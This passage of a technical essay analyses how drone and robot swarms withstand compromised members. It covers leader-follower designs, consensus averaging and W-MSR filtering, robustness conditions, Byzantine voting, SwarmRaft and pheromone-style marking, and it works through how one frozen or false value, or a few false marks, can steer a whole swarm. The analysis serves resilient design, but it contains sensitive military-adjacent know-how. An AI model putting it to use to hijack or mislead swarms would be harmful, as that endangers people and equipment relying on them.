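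A compromised follower does the least harm. If information flows only downward, it can't mislead the other members. It may leave its place, do its job badly or hit a neighbour, as one boat hit another off California, but the others still have a reliable reference. However, followers out of the leader's range often take their reference from other followers, which may be compromised. Yuan and Ishii (2025), in *Dynamic Leader-Follower Consensus with Adversaries*, simulated a group that was supposed to form a square around a moving leader. One Byzantine follower gave its neighbours two different positions, and the uncompromised followers split into two groups and never formed the square, even though the leader sent correct information throughout. When the followers relayed messages over two links instead of one, they had enough correct information for a rule that discards extreme values to work,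 and they formed the square.

The main results of Yuan and Ishii rely on the common assumption that the leader is secure and that its direct followers know which vehicle it is. According to *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024), the leader-follower version of the problem only requires the sound followers to converge, and engineers design the leader's behaviour separately. A swarm that follows a hijacked leader would therefore still meet the requirement. Some methods add "trusted" members, which by definition an attacker cannot compromise.

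Yuan and Ishii also consider leaders that may be compromised. They use several leaders, with all the sound ones sending the same reference at the same time. Withstanding one bad leader requires at least three, so that a follower can discard the highest and lowest values and still have one left. This works if the leaders fail independently. If one false satellite signal reaches all three, they will agree on a wrong position. Similarly, a false order at the source of their common reference would reach the followers confirmed by all three leaders.

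### Losing a leader and obeying a bad one

Engineers have good remedies for losing a leader. The simplest is a fixed order of succession, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that only vehicles with the necessary capabilities can take over. A swarm with one well-equipped leader and nineteen simple followers may have no vehicle that can replace the leader.

A swarm usually hands leadership to another drone when the leader stops sending messages. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), the swarm's software removes a drone from the roster when its regular "heartbeat" messages stop. A drone can also report its own faults, and if it can still fly, the software gives it easier work, such as relaying messages from high altitude. But a spoofed leader's diagnostics may not detect any fault, and a hijacked leader can keep sending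 heartbeats.

Elections have the same gap. In Raft, a protocol that many computer networks use to keep their machines in agreement, members elect a leader and vote again when they stop hearing from it. *SwarmRaft* (Dev, Madhwal and colleagues, 2025) adapts Raft to drones that may receive false satellite positions. The drones elect a leader and send it their satellite readings and their measured distances from one another. The leader checks whether each reading fits the distances, replaces those that don't with estimates based on the other drones, and sends the results to everyone. The scheme should work as long as most of the drones have reliable sensors. Because the leader also checks its own reading, it need not mislead the others even if it is spoofed.

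But Dev and colleagues assume that every drone's computer and radio can be trusted. If an enemy hijacked the leader, a compromised drone would be checking the rest. They chose this limit because protocols that withstand untrustworthy members are more complex and they expected most failures to be crashes. That is sensible for parcel delivery or crop spraying, two of their examples, but much harder to defend for a military swarm, which an enemy has good reason to try to take over.

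### The Self-organizing Nervous System

The most developed example of replaceable leadership comes from the Université Libre de Bruxelles. In an early version, described in *Virtual Nervous Systems for Self-Assembling Robots* (2015), robots that physically joined together handed control to a single "brain". *Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms* (Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to ground robots and drones that connect by radio.

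Each robot starts as the brain of a one-robot system, with its own copy of the software, the mission goals and a plan of the formation to build. When two robots see each other, each tries to recruit the other, and they compare their systems' quality scores. The score is random by default, but a programmer can tie it to the mission. The robot from the lower-scoring system becomes the other's "child" and brings any children of its own. Its new parent gives it a place in the formation or passes it up or down the hierarchy. Sensor information then travels up to the brain, and movement instructions travel down.

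The hierarchy can split and re-form at any time. A robot that loses its parent becomes a brain again and keeps the robots below it. If the top brain fails, the nearest robot replaces it immediately and continues with the same formation and mission goals. Each child also weighs its parent's instructions against what it detects nearby, so it can steer around an obstacle on its own. That should offer some protection against a brain whose instructions would cause a collision, but not against one that leads the swarm along a clear path to the wrong place.

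Zhu and colleagues tested the system on four missions: crossing an obstacle field, sweeping a space between walls, choosing the widest opening in a wall, and finding lost robots. For each mission, they ran at least five trials with real robots, usually eight at a time, and fifty simulated trials with up to 65 robots. The robots completed the mission in every trial. In larger simulations, the robots only had to form a hierarchy. All groups of up to 125 robots did so in the time allowed, but groups of 220 to 250 failed to in about a fifth of trials.

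The researchers also shut down real robots, including the brain, by remote control, and the others reorganised. Losing a drone sometimes cut off the ground robots that depended on its camera, but the robots still connected carried on. In simulations with 65 robots, the remaining robots finished the mission even when about two-thirds of the swarm had failed. After the whole swarm lost its vision or its radio links for 30 seconds, it reassembled with at most three robots left behind.

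In all of these failures, robots stopped or the entire swarm temporarily could not see or communicate, but no robot sent false information or tried to mislead the others. The robots also worked without satellite navigation, so the trials offer no evidence about spoofed positions. The results are strong evidence that the system can survive losing its leader, but they don't show how it would perform under a compromised leader.

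Some features of the design suggest that a bad brain would be a serious problem. In the mission with the openings, the swarm reorganised around the robot that first detected the widest one. This efficiently puts the best-informed robot in charge, but only if its measurement is right. If a faulty camera exaggerated the width of a gap, the swarm would presumably follow the robot with that camera. Replacing the brain might not help against misalignment either, because the successor inherits the same mission goals and runs the same software. The swarm needs that continuity after a crash, but it would preserve the problem if the goals or the software were at fault.

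### Leaders that nobody appointed

A group can also follow members that have no special rank. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, simulated animals that cannot tell which of their companions know the way. Each animal turns away from neighbours that are too close. Otherwise it moves towards the neighbours within a certain range and aligns itself with them. A few "informed" animals also have a preferred direction, and they add it to the direction their neighbours suggest:

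new direction = social direction + ω × preferred direction

The weight ω sets how strongly an informed animal favours its own preference. When ω is zero, the animal follows the group, and when ω is above one, its own preference influences it more than its neighbours do.

A small informed minority was enough to guide the group, and larger groups needed a smaller proportion of informed members. Couzin and colleagues note that only about 5% of the bees in a real swarm guide it to a new nest. In their simulations, when an intermediate number of animals were informed, a higher ω made the group's course more accurate but also made the group more likely to break up. *Best-of-n decision making by human groups* similarly found that groups of people with an informed minority chose correctly more often and agreed faster.

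In this model, an "informed" animal is only one that has a preferred direction, and the equations work the same way if that direction is wrong. In a flocking swarm with no official leader, a spoofed drone that holds a false course might therefore steer uncompromised drones that are following their neighbours, and a search for a leader would not identify it.

How far this applies to a military swarm depends on whether its other members have a preferred direction. The uninformed animals in the model have none, whereas drones may each carry the planned route. Couzin and colleagues also ran simulations in which two informed factions disagreed. When their directions differed widely, the group usually chose the majority's, even with six informed animals against five in a group of a hundred. When the directions were close, the group took a course between them. *Collective animal navigation and migratory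 culture*, a later review, reports the same pattern in both models and observations of animals. If most drones know the route, then, a few compromised ones should be unable to lead the swarm somewhere completely different, but they might still shift its course. Giving every drone its own copy of the route is a fairly easy way to protect the swarm, although it makes the swarm harder to redirect.

### Why armed forces may still want a leader

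Despite these weaknesses, the leader-follower design remains in use because the alternatives are hard to manage. Zhu and colleagues write that even experienced researchers often develop leaderless swarm behaviours through long trial and error, and that such swarms can be slow to decide. With a leader, a user can program the whole swarm as if it were one robot. Oğuz adds that in a fast aerial swarm the situation may change before neighbours can agree on a response, and that without a coordinator each drone has to decide from partial information.

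A leader also gives the commander an obvious place to send orders. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli attribute the predictability of central control partly to fairly specific orders that pass through a single controller to the rest of the swarm. They rate its speed less favorably. The controller has to turn each order into instructions for each vehicle, and in a hierarchy the delay grows with the size of the swarm. A leader-follower design probably saves time in making decisions rather than in distributing them, and the saving is likely to be greatest in small groups.

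The drawback is that the risk is very uneven. Suppose that in a swarm of twenty, a bad follower affects only itself and a bad leader affects all twenty. A random fault in one vehicle then affects only about two vehicles on average, but in the worst case it affects the whole swarm. The average is a poor guide to the risk from an enemy, who does not choose targets at random.

When risk is concentrated in a leader, the owner at least knows what to protect. The owner can give one leader better navigation, stronger security and most of the operator's attention, which would be far too expensive to do for every vehicle. This advantage is weaker when leaders are replaceable. If any robot can become the brain, as in the Brussels system, the swarm can survive the loss of almost any member, but every member must be trustworthy enough to lead.

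## Consensus swarms: how one false value spreads and how filtering limits it

A designer who does not want to trust any one vehicle that far can do without a leader. In a consensus swarm, the members exchange values, such as an altitude, a heading or a meeting place, and adjust them until they agree. Under the most common rule, a single member that never changes its value can draw all the others to that value. Much of the confidence in such swarms nevertheless comes from having no leader for an enemy to seize. Scharre argued that nobody could hijack one as a whole, and Bates and Quick defined a swarm partly by its lack of a lead drone.

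### One member that never updates

Engineers call the rule linear consensus:

x_i(t+1) = Σ w_ij x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is the value that member i holds in round t, and w_ij is the weight that member i gives to the value of member j. The sum covers member i itself and the neighbours it hears from. The weights are positive and add up to one, so each new value is an average of old ones. The simplest choice is equal weights. If every member follows the rule, they all end up agreeing, as long as at least one member's value can reach all the others, directly or through other members.

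Suppose three drones are settling on an altitude and each hears the other two. Two start at 200 metres, and the third is stuck at 500. In each round, the two working drones adopt the average of all three values. Their value rises to 300 metres after one round, 367 after two, 411 after three and 495 after ten. The average always lies between their own value and 500, and the stuck drone never changes its value, so they can settle only at 500.

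Adding more drones slows this but does not stop it. In a swarm of twenty where every drone hears every other, the gap shrinks by a twentieth each round, so about ninety rounds remove 99% of it. At ten rounds a second, that takes nine seconds, which leaves a human supervisor little time to notice and respond.

*Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier proofs that one compromised member can bring all the others to any value it chooses, in effect becoming the leader of a swarm that was designed without one. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) adds that this value can be arbitrarily far from where the group started.

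This differs from the animal groups that Couzin and colleagues simulated, where a larger informed faction usually beat a smaller one. Their informed animals added their own preference at every step. In linear consensus, a sound drone's first reading enters the calculation once, and every later round dilutes it. Drones that kept mixing in their own fresh readings should resist a frozen neighbour better, but they would never agree completely.

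A compromised member can mislead the swarm without breaking the averaging rule. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022) point out in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* that it could start from a false value and then follow the rule faithfully. Nobody else knows what its sensor measured, so nobody can detect the lie. No method can therefore guarantee that the swarm finds the true average of its members' readings, and designers can only limit how far a false value moves the result.

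### Discarding the extremes

The best-known way of limiting it is Weighted-Mean Subsequence Reduced, or W-MSR. LeBlanc and colleagues used the same steps under another name, in work that the US Army Research Office and Lockheed Martin helped to fund. The designer first chooses F, the number of compromised members that the swarm should tolerate. In each round, every sound member then does the following:

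1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It looks at the values larger than its own. If there are F or more, it discards the F largest. If there are fewer than F, it discards all of them. It then does the same with the values smaller than its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own, which it never discards.

If a drone holds the value 12 and receives 10, 11, 13, 14 and 90, plain averaging of all six gives 25, which is higher than any uncompromised drone reported. With F set to 1, W-MSR drops 10 and 90 and averages the remaining 11, 12, 13 and 14 to get 12.5.

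The drone discarded a valid 10 along with the false 90. It does not identify which neighbour sent the false value, and it will take input from that neighbour again in the next round. Engineers have proposed blocklists and shared ledgers for the separate task of identifying and excluding a bad member.

Any false value that survives step 2 lies within the range of the sound values, so the average does too. If a false value higher than every sound value survived, the drone must already have discarded F values at least as high, and those would also be false. That would make F+1 false values among its neighbours, which is more than the designer assumed. The same reasoning applies at the low end. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the sound members' values never leave the range spanned by their starting values, whatever the shape of the network.

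They also simulated a network in which the member with the most links turned malicious and tried to bring the rest to a value of 2, while the sound members started between 0 and 1. It succeeded with linear consensus but failed with filtering. Filtering also slowed agreement, and the malicious member could still have brought the group to any value between 0 and 1.

Filtering protects a swarm better when its sound members closely agree to begin with. If their altitude estimates run from 195 to 205 metres, a compromised drone can do little damage. But if they are choosing a search area and their first proposals are spread over thirty kilometres, a compromised drone may be able to move the swarm a long way without sending a value that looks extreme.

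### Why a well-connected network can still get stuck

Filtering keeps the sound members within a safe range, but it does not ensure that they agree. Suppose there are two flights of ten drones, and each drone receives values from the nine others in its own flight and from exactly one drone in the other. The first flight holds 200 metres and the second holds 300. With F set to 1, every drone in the first flight discards the single 300 it receives as extreme, and every drone in the second discards its single 200. No drone ever changes its value, so the two flights never agree, even though none of the drones is compromised.

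This network is very well connected by the usual measure, connectivity, which is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the network. Here that number is ten. Pirani and colleagues use a network of this kind to show that the gap between connectivity and what the filter needs can be arbitrarily large.

Connectivity counts the separate paths a message can take between drones, including paths through other drones. If a drone receives conflicting accounts of a distant drone's value by two paths, a third can break the tie. Withstanding F malicious members this way requires a connectivity of 2F+1. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) notes that with 2F or less, F malicious members acting together can prevent agreement on some calculations, whatever method the others use. But methods that use these paths generally require each member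 to know the layout of the whole network and do a lot of computing. A drone running W-MSR uses only what its neighbours send it directly, so the swarm's resistance depends on how many direct links run from one group to another.

LeBlanc and colleagues measure this with a property called robustness, which has two versions. Both involve checking every pair of non-overlapping groups of members.

- A network is r-robust if, for every such pair, at least one of the groups contains a member with at least r neighbours outside its own group.
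- A network is (r,s)-robust if, for every such pair, at least one of three things is true: every member of the first group has at least r neighbours outside it, every member of the second group does, or the two groups together contain at least s members with that many outside neighbours.

The two flights fail the first test for r = 2 because no drone has more than one neighbour outside its own flight. If one drone had two, it could discard only one of the two outside values, and the other would start to move its value toward the other flight's. The number s matters because the drones that link the groups may be compromised. If there were only F of them, all F could be malicious, and no sound member would carry information between the groups.

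For a network whose links do not change, the exact conditions are as follows.

| Compromised members | Condition for W-MSR to bring the sound members to agreement | Status of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| At most F malicious members in the whole swarm | (F+1,F+1)-robust | Necessary and sufficient |
| At most F malicious members among the neighbours of any one sound member | (2F+1)-robust | Sufficient; (F+1)-robustness is necessary |

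Pirani and colleagues report that (2F+1)-robustness also suffices when the F bad neighbours are Byzantine and send different values to different drones. They add that some 2F-robust networks fail, so a designer cannot safely relax the requirement in general.

The two conditions are easy to confuse because one implies the other. *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (2020) gives the rule that any (r+s−1)-robust network is also (r,s)-robust. Setting both r and s to F+1 shows that a (2F+1)-robust network is always (F+1,F+1)-robust, which is the first condition. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) accordingly gives (2F+1)-robustness for both cases. This is correct, but a reader could easily mistake it for the minimum in both. LeBlanc and colleagues describe a nine-member network that can withstand any one malicious member because it is (2,2)-robust,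 even though it is not 3-robust. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) clearly distinguishes the two conditions.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A designer who checks only for (F+1,F+1)-robustness protects the swarm against F malicious members in total, but not against F near every drone. In a large swarm, the second threat can involve far more vehicles. Ten compromised drones in a hundred still count as F = 1 under that threat if no sound drone hears more than one of them. However, the ten would have to be scattered, and false satellite signals would probably affect neighbouring drones together.

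The same nine-member network also shows that connectivity is a poor guide to how well filtering works. Its connectivity is five, which would be enough to defeat two malicious members by comparing paths, but when the network filters with F set to 2, its sound members can stay divided forever. Another network in the same paper has a connectivity of only three but is more robust.

### What the filter costs

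Someone has to choose F before the mission, and setting it too low or too high causes problems. Suppose the drone that holds 12 has two bad neighbours and receives 10, 11, 13, 90 and 95. With F still at 1, it discards 95 and 10, keeps the 90, and moves to 31.5. If a cautious designer had instead set F to 3 in the original example, the drone would have discarded all three larger values and both smaller ones, and stayed at 12 without using any of its neighbours' values. F is a guess about how many members an enemy will compromise, and a fault shared by every member would affect more members than any F allows for.

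Robust networks also need many links. In an (F+1,F+1)-robust network, every member must hear at least 2F+1 others, which means three for F = 1 and seven for F = 3. As the two flights show, having enough links does not guarantee robustness, because they must also be in the right places. One safe way to build such a network is to start with a small group in which everyone hears everyone, then connect each new member to at least 2F+1 existing ones. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that adding members this way preserves robustness. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) studies how to achieve the greatest possible robustness with the fewest links.

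Checking a network that has formed by itself is much harder. The definition covers every pair of non-overlapping groups of drones, and a swarm of twenty has about 1.7 billion such pairs. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* describes the check as coNP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the network grows. Drones in flight constantly gain and lose links, so they could not rely on a full check every few seconds.

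Relaying can make up for some missing links. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) adapts the filter to members that pass on messages over several links. In Yuan and Ishii's simulation, the followers formed their square only once they could relay messages this way. However, a compromised relay may alter the messages it passes on.

The filter's least obvious drawback is that it can discard a correct value when few drones report it. Suppose one drone in a swarm flying at 200 metres detects a mast and raises its own value to 260. With F set to 1, each neighbour that receives a single 260 discards it. The drone that detected the mast receives only 200 from its neighbours, so averaging pulls its own value back down. If its software keeps the value at 260, it behaves exactly like the frozen drone that the filter is meant to resist. A neighbour begins to climb only when at least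 F+1 of the drones it receives values from report the higher value, because it discards F of them. Raising F to guard against more compromised drones therefore also raises the number of drones that must correctly report an obstacle before a neighbour responds.

Pirani and colleagues give an example of the same effect in a related problem, where members look for the choice that best suits the whole group. All the members are sound, but a few have different requirements, and no other member has more than F of these few among its neighbours. The filtered group settles on exactly what everyone else wanted, ignoring the few. This may be tolerable for an altitude, but it is a serious drawback in reconnaissance, where a swarm flies so that one member may see what the others can't. Warnings of obstacles or threats probably need a different channel from the values that the swarm averages.

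Positions are harder to filter because they have more than one coordinate, so there is no obvious way to sort them from smallest to largest. A drone can filter each coordinate separately, which on a map keeps the result inside a rectangle around the points that the sound drones propose. But if those points lie along a road that runs north-east, most of the rectangle is open country. Stricter methods keep the result within the area that the sound points enclose, but they need more neighbours. To withstand F bad positions in d dimensions, a drone must have at least (F+1)(d+1) positions to work with, which for a single bad position means six on a map and eight in the air.

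### Keeping moving drones in a robust network

Most of these results assume that the links already meet the condition. Drones are usually linked only while within radio range of each other, so moving can break the condition that protects them. Earlier methods made robots hold a fixed pattern of links, or required each robot to have data on the state of the whole group, which it could get only from neighbours that might send false values.

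*Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) replaces the full robustness check with a simple count. In a swarm of n robots, each sound robot must keep at least F + ⌊n/2⌋ neighbours, with n/2 rounded down. This works because the smaller of any two separate groups has at most half the robots. A robot in that group can have at most ⌊n/2⌋ − 1 neighbours inside it, which leaves at least F + 1 outside. Each robot can count its own neighbours without a map of the network.

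A simulation tested the controller with eleven robots, two of them malicious, so each sound robot had to keep seven neighbours. The robots had orders to move in four different directions, which would have broken up the network. The controller let them spread out until going further would have left them with too few neighbours, then held them there without collisions, and the sound robots reached agreement. In some runs, the malicious robots also misreported how well connected they were. The group bunched up when they understated it and spread out more when they overstated it, but the sound robots still reached agreement in both cases.

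These results depend on some generous assumptions. The malicious robots lied only in their messages and moved exactly as the uncompromised ones did. Lee and Panagou justify this by suggesting that a compromised robot would try to avoid notice. That may be true if the attacker wants to spy on the swarm, but not if the attacker wants to cause a collision. Their proof also covers only misreports of connectivity that are off by a constant amount.

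The larger obstacle for armed forces is the number of neighbors each drone needs. In a swarm of a hundred, with F set to 1, every drone must stay within radio range of at least 51 others. A swarm can easily check itself under this rule, but its drones must stay close together. A search line or a border patrol cannot do that, and covering a wide area is one of the main reasons for using a swarm. A designed network with 2F+1 links for each new member needs far fewer links and lets the swarm spread out, but the drones have to preserve its pattern as they move.

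### Following a leader through the filter

The same filter can protect followers from false values while they take their reference from several leaders. Ordinary robustness ensures only that the sound members agree on some value. Followers must agree on the leaders' value, so the condition here is strong robustness. A network is strongly r-robust with respect to its leaders if every group of followers contains at least one member with r or more neighbours outside that group. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (Lee and Panagou, 2024) cites the main result: if the network is strongly (2F+1)-robust at all times, sound followers that use W-MSR converge on the sound leaders' value, even when each has as many as F malicious neighbours, some of which may be leaders.

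This property is much easier to check than leaderless robustness. The check starts by marking all the leaders, then marks every follower that hears from at least r marked members, and repeats this step until nothing changes. If every follower ends up marked, the network is strongly r-robust. The first follower marked must hear from r leaders, so protection against F malicious neighbours requires at least 2F+1 leaders. This extends the minimum of three leaders when one is bad. Followers further from the leaders can take the reference from other followers.

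In one simulation, six leaders tried to spread out in different directions while eight followers kept the network connected. One leader and one follower were malicious. The leaders stopped dispersing when the network was about to lose the required robustness, the followers gathered in the middle, and the non-malicious followers adopted the correct value. In a second test, fifteen robots had to pass through two cluttered environments. Robots that could rearrange their links got through each in about 12 seconds. Robots that had to keep a fixed set of links failed in 36 of 50 attempts in one environment and 18 of 50 in the other, and averaged more than 45 seconds when they succeeded.

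The researchers also flew eight very small drones indoors, with four leaders and four followers, one of them malicious. Each drone displayed its current value as a coloured light, and the uncompromised followers' lights came to match the leaders'. The flight is better evidence than a simulation, but a computer on the ground calculated the drones' movements, and a camera system tracked their positions. The test shows that the filter works on messages between real aircraft under good conditions, but not whether drones could maintain the network by themselves when radios are jammed and position data is unreliable.

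### Choosing by vote

A swarm can settle on an altitude or heading by averaging, but some decisions have no useful middle value, such as whether to search the northern valley or the southern one. For these, the swarm needs a vote that leaves all the sound members with the same choice. Byzantine members make this harder by telling different neighbours different things.

Three drones cannot guarantee such an agreement if one of them may be Byzantine. Suppose drone C tells drone A that it votes north, but drone B reports that C voted south. Either C gave two answers or B is misreporting, and A cannot tell which. Adding a fourth drone, D, solves the problem. If C is sound and B is lying, A hears "north" from both C and D, and those two reports outvote B's. If C gave different answers, the other three can compare what they received from C and apply the same majority rule to the same three reports.

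In general, a swarm needs at least 3F+1 members to reach agreement when up to F of them may be Byzantine, so fewer than a third can be compromised. Pirani and colleagues explain that a member may know what another told it but not what that member told everyone else. The network must also have a connectivity of at least 2F+1. Under the 3F+1 bound, the smallest of the Ukrainian swarms that Militarnyi described, with three drones, could not tolerate any Byzantine member. Given enough links, a swarm of eight could tolerate two, and a swarm of twenty-five could tolerate eight.

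Many practical systems accept a weaker guarantee in return for speed and simplicity. Raft, for example, assumes that members may crash but do not send false information. It keeps working as long as a majority of members can communicate, so a group of five machines can survive the loss of two. Byzantine agreement needs more members to tolerate the same number of faults, because a faulty member may cast false votes instead of crashing. Tolerating F crashed members takes at least 2F+1 members in total, while tolerating F members that send false information takes at least 3F+1. A buyer who confuses these similar bounds could pay for a swarm that tolerates losses and believe that it tolerates hijacking.

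### SwarmRaft and what its checks assume

SwarmRaft, the adaptation of Raft in which drones check one another's satellite positions, lies between these two cases. Dev and colleagues allow up to f drones to have satellite receivers that report anything, provided the swarm has at least 2f+1 drones. They call this Byzantine fault tolerance, but it covers only faults in the sensors. Every drone's computer and radio must still follow the protocol. Each drone must also know its true starting position, have reliable inertial navigation (which tracks movement from on-board motion sensors), receive every message on time, and be able to communicate with all the others.

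The leader compares each satellite reading with estimates of the drone's position, one from each of the other drones. An estimate counts as a vote against the reading if the two differ by more than normal noise would explain. If there are enough votes against the reading, the leader replaces it with the median of the estimates. Like the filter in W-MSR, a median limits the influence of a few extreme values.

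Dev and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulation, although they promise in their introduction to evaluate it across urban and natural terrain. They simulated swarms of five, ten and fifteen drones, varied the number of compromised drones from one to all but one, and repeated each case ten times. On average, the corrected positions were closer to the truth than the raw satellite readings, even when most of the drones were receiving false positions.

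That last result goes beyond what the voting can guarantee, and the inertial navigation probably accounts for much of it. The scheme assumes that even a spoofed drone has a trustworthy record of its own movements. If the check flags most of the swarm, the software stops using the median and relies on that record alone. Real inertial systems drift, so a long flight under continuous spoofing would be a much harder test.

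The correction is also only partial. In the published formula, each estimate that goes into the median blends the distance-based position with the suspect satellite reading. If the two sources are equally noisy in normal use, they get equal weight, and a false shift of 300 metres would still leave an error of about 150 metres. Dev and colleagues leave lost messages, delays and trials on physical drones to future work.

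## Swarms coordinated by traces and local cues

Filtering out false values takes many radio links, and an enemy can jam them. Swarms that use stigmergy or flocking can coordinate without direct messages, because their members respond to marks left in their surroundings or to neighbours they can see. But a vehicle that follows a mark usually cannot tell who left it, or whether it was ever accurate.

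### How marks coordinate a group

Pierre-Paul Grassé, the zoologist who coined the term stigmergy, wanted to explain how termites rebuild a nest when none of them directs the work. In *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, Theraulaz and Bonabeau recount that he proposed that each termite responds to the state of the nest. A half-built structure prompts a termite to add to it, and the changed structure prompts the next addition, by the same termite or another.

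Ants do something similar with scent. An ant that finds food lays a trail on its way home, and others follow the trail, find the food and strengthen the scent. Because the scent evaporates, a trail to an exhausted source disappears once ants stop renewing it. Software can imitate this with a grid of cells, each holding a number for the strength of the mark there:

new strength = old strength − fading rate × time elapsed

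A mark with a strength of 1,000 and a fading rate of one unit per second lasts just under 17 minutes unless a member renews it. Fading also keeps a group exploring, because otherwise all its members would crowd onto the routes they already know, according to the review *Balancing Collective Exploration and Exploitation in Multi-Agent and Multi-Robot Systems*.

The fading rate is hard to choose. If "already searched" marks expire after twenty minutes and the swarm needs forty to cover its area, the drones will start searching the same ground again halfway through. If the marks last all day, the swarm will miss a vehicle that drives into a valley after the first search.

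### Marks on the ground and marks on a map

Robots can leave physical marks, though so far mostly in laboratories. In *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, Salman, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024) describe earlier robots that laid trails of alcohol or wax. These would be impractical in most real settings because alcohol is flammable and wax needs a heater. Their own eight small robots shone ultraviolet light onto a coated floor, which turned from white to magenta and faded back in about 50 seconds. This method is safer, but it requires coating the floor beforehand.

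The marks gave the robots a shared memory. In one task, coloured lights identified the more valuable of two zones, where the robots had to gather. Halfway through, the researchers switched the lights off, but robots with automatically designed software used their marks to stay in or near the right zone. In another task, the robots could gather anywhere, and software written by human designers made them mark the floor continuously. This worked in simulation, but the real robots got stuck in patches of their own marks and ended up in separate clusters, even though nobody had tampered with them.

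Aircraft cannot easily mark the ground below them, so a military swarm is more likely to put its marks on a digital map. *Distributed Pheromone-Based Swarming Control of Unmanned Air and Ground Vehicles for RSTA* (Sauter, Mathews and colleagues, 2008) reports a demonstration at NASA's Wallops Island. Uncrewed aircraft and ground robots used "digital pheromones" to organise surveillance of an area and recognise targets, with no central processing and little operator input. They also coped with some unplanned hardware failures without human help, but the demonstration does not appear to have included false marks.

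Such a map does not have to be stored on one computer. *Buzz* (2015), which presents a programming language for robot swarms, describes "virtual stigmergy", a shared table in which one robot changes an entry and others react to the change. In the version that *Congestion and Scalability in Robot Swarms* (2023) uses, each entry has a label, a value, a version number and the ID of the robot that changed it. A robot that receives a newer version replaces its own copy and broadcasts the new one, but the version number does not show whether the entry is correct.

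The copies stay the same only while a chain of radio links connects the robots. So the immunity to jamming that Scharre saw in stigmergy applies to marks on the ground but not to digital marks, which travel by radio. If jamming splits a swarm in two, each half still has a map to work from, which is better than losing a leader. But the two maps will start to differ, and one half may search valleys that the other has already searched.

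Robots can also carry their marks back to a central nest. In the simulations in *Adaptive Repulsive Pheromone Clustering for Foraging Robot Swarms* (Pena-Caballero, Tarawneh and Lu, 2026), sixteen robots recorded the places they had searched and reported them when they returned. The nest grouped these records into zones and sent robots to search outside those zones. Compared with an earlier method, this cut the time needed to find the last tenth of the resources by 13% when the resources lay in clusters and by 22% when they were scattered at random, but increased it by 32% in a third, more uneven layout. Such a swarm can tolerate long gaps in communication, but every robot again depends on a central point.

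### Marks without authors

Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe an experiment on a solitary wasp that builds a curved mud funnel over its nest hole. The wasp works in five stages, and each completed stage prompts it to begin the next. In 1978 a researcher named Smith made a hole in the neck of a part-built funnel. The new hole looked like the one that normally prompts a wasp to start building, so the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first, even though Smith had made the hole.

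A robot that follows a mark on the ground has the same limitation. In a consensus swarm, a drone knows which neighbour sent each value, but a patch of magenta floor could have come from any robot. A mark on a digital map can carry its author's ID, but this doesn't reveal a hijacked drone, whose ID is genuine. Physical marks have the advantage of looking the same to every robot, so a bad member cannot use one to give different neighbours different information, the way a Byzantine member of a consensus swarm can.

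The three kinds of compromise affect a swarm's marks differently. A spoofed drone may search a valley properly, find it empty, and mark the next valley as clear because its position estimate is wrong. A robot that marks the ground can't make this mistake, since it leaves the mark where it is. A hijacked drone can mark a place it never searched as clear. A misaligned drone may leave accurate but unhelpful marks. For example, the search drone that kept reporting the same car park would keep attracting others to it.

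In each case the mark may remain after the drone has gone. Ants have the same problem. Czaczkes, Olivera-Rodriguez and Poissonnier (2024) note in *Ants (Lasius niger) deposit more pheromone close to food sources* that ants cannot remove a trail that is wrong or out of date, and do not try to update it. An operator can delete false entries from a digital map, but must first work out which ones are false. If the map does not record who made each mark, the safest course may be to erase everything and search again.

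### Hacking the Colony

*Hacking the Colony* (Aswale, López and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known measurement of the damage that false marks can do. In its simulation, 1,024 ant-like agents searched for food and carried it to a nest. Agents leaving the nest laid "home" marks, and agents that had found food laid "food" marks on the way back. An agent looking for food sampled the cells around it and usually headed for the strongest food mark it found. A small share of the agents, called detractors, laid food marks that led nowhere. The other agents could not tell these marks from real ones, or detractors from honest agents.

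The researchers averaged 20 runs of 50,000 steps for each combination of the share of detractors and how quickly their false marks faded. When the marks never faded, four detractors, 0.39% of the colony, cut the food that each honest agent collected to about 5% of normal.

False marks that faded at the normal rate were also very harmful, though they required more detractors. With 3.13% detractors, or 32 agents, the honest agents collected an average of 0.14 food items each, compared with 21.74 with no detractors. Only 13% of them delivered any food, nearly all in the first fifth of the run. After that, most of the successful agents returned to the nest and got trapped among the false marks around it. When the false marks faded five times as fast as real ones, similar damage required 12.5% detractors.

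The honest agents in this simulation kept acting on the false trail but never copied it, because they laid food marks only after finding food, whereas in linear consensus each honest drone that adopts part of a false value passes it on. The false marks also persisted because the simulation kept only the stronger of two marks of the same kind in a cell. Honest marks therefore could not dilute a strong false mark the way honest values dilute a false one in an average.

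Aswale and colleagues changed the fading rate of the false marks alone, so their experiment is weaker support for faster fading as a remedy than it appears. A designer who cannot tell false marks from true ones would have to make both fade faster, and the swarm would then lose the record of its real discoveries sooner as well.

### Warning marks

Aswale and colleagues also tested a defence. Honest agents looking for food laid a third, "cautionary" mark, which grew stronger the longer they followed food marks without finding anything. If the cautionary mark in a cell was stronger than the food mark, agents ignored the food mark. Finding food restored an agent's "patience" and made its cautionary marks weak again, so agents left few warnings on trails that really led to food.

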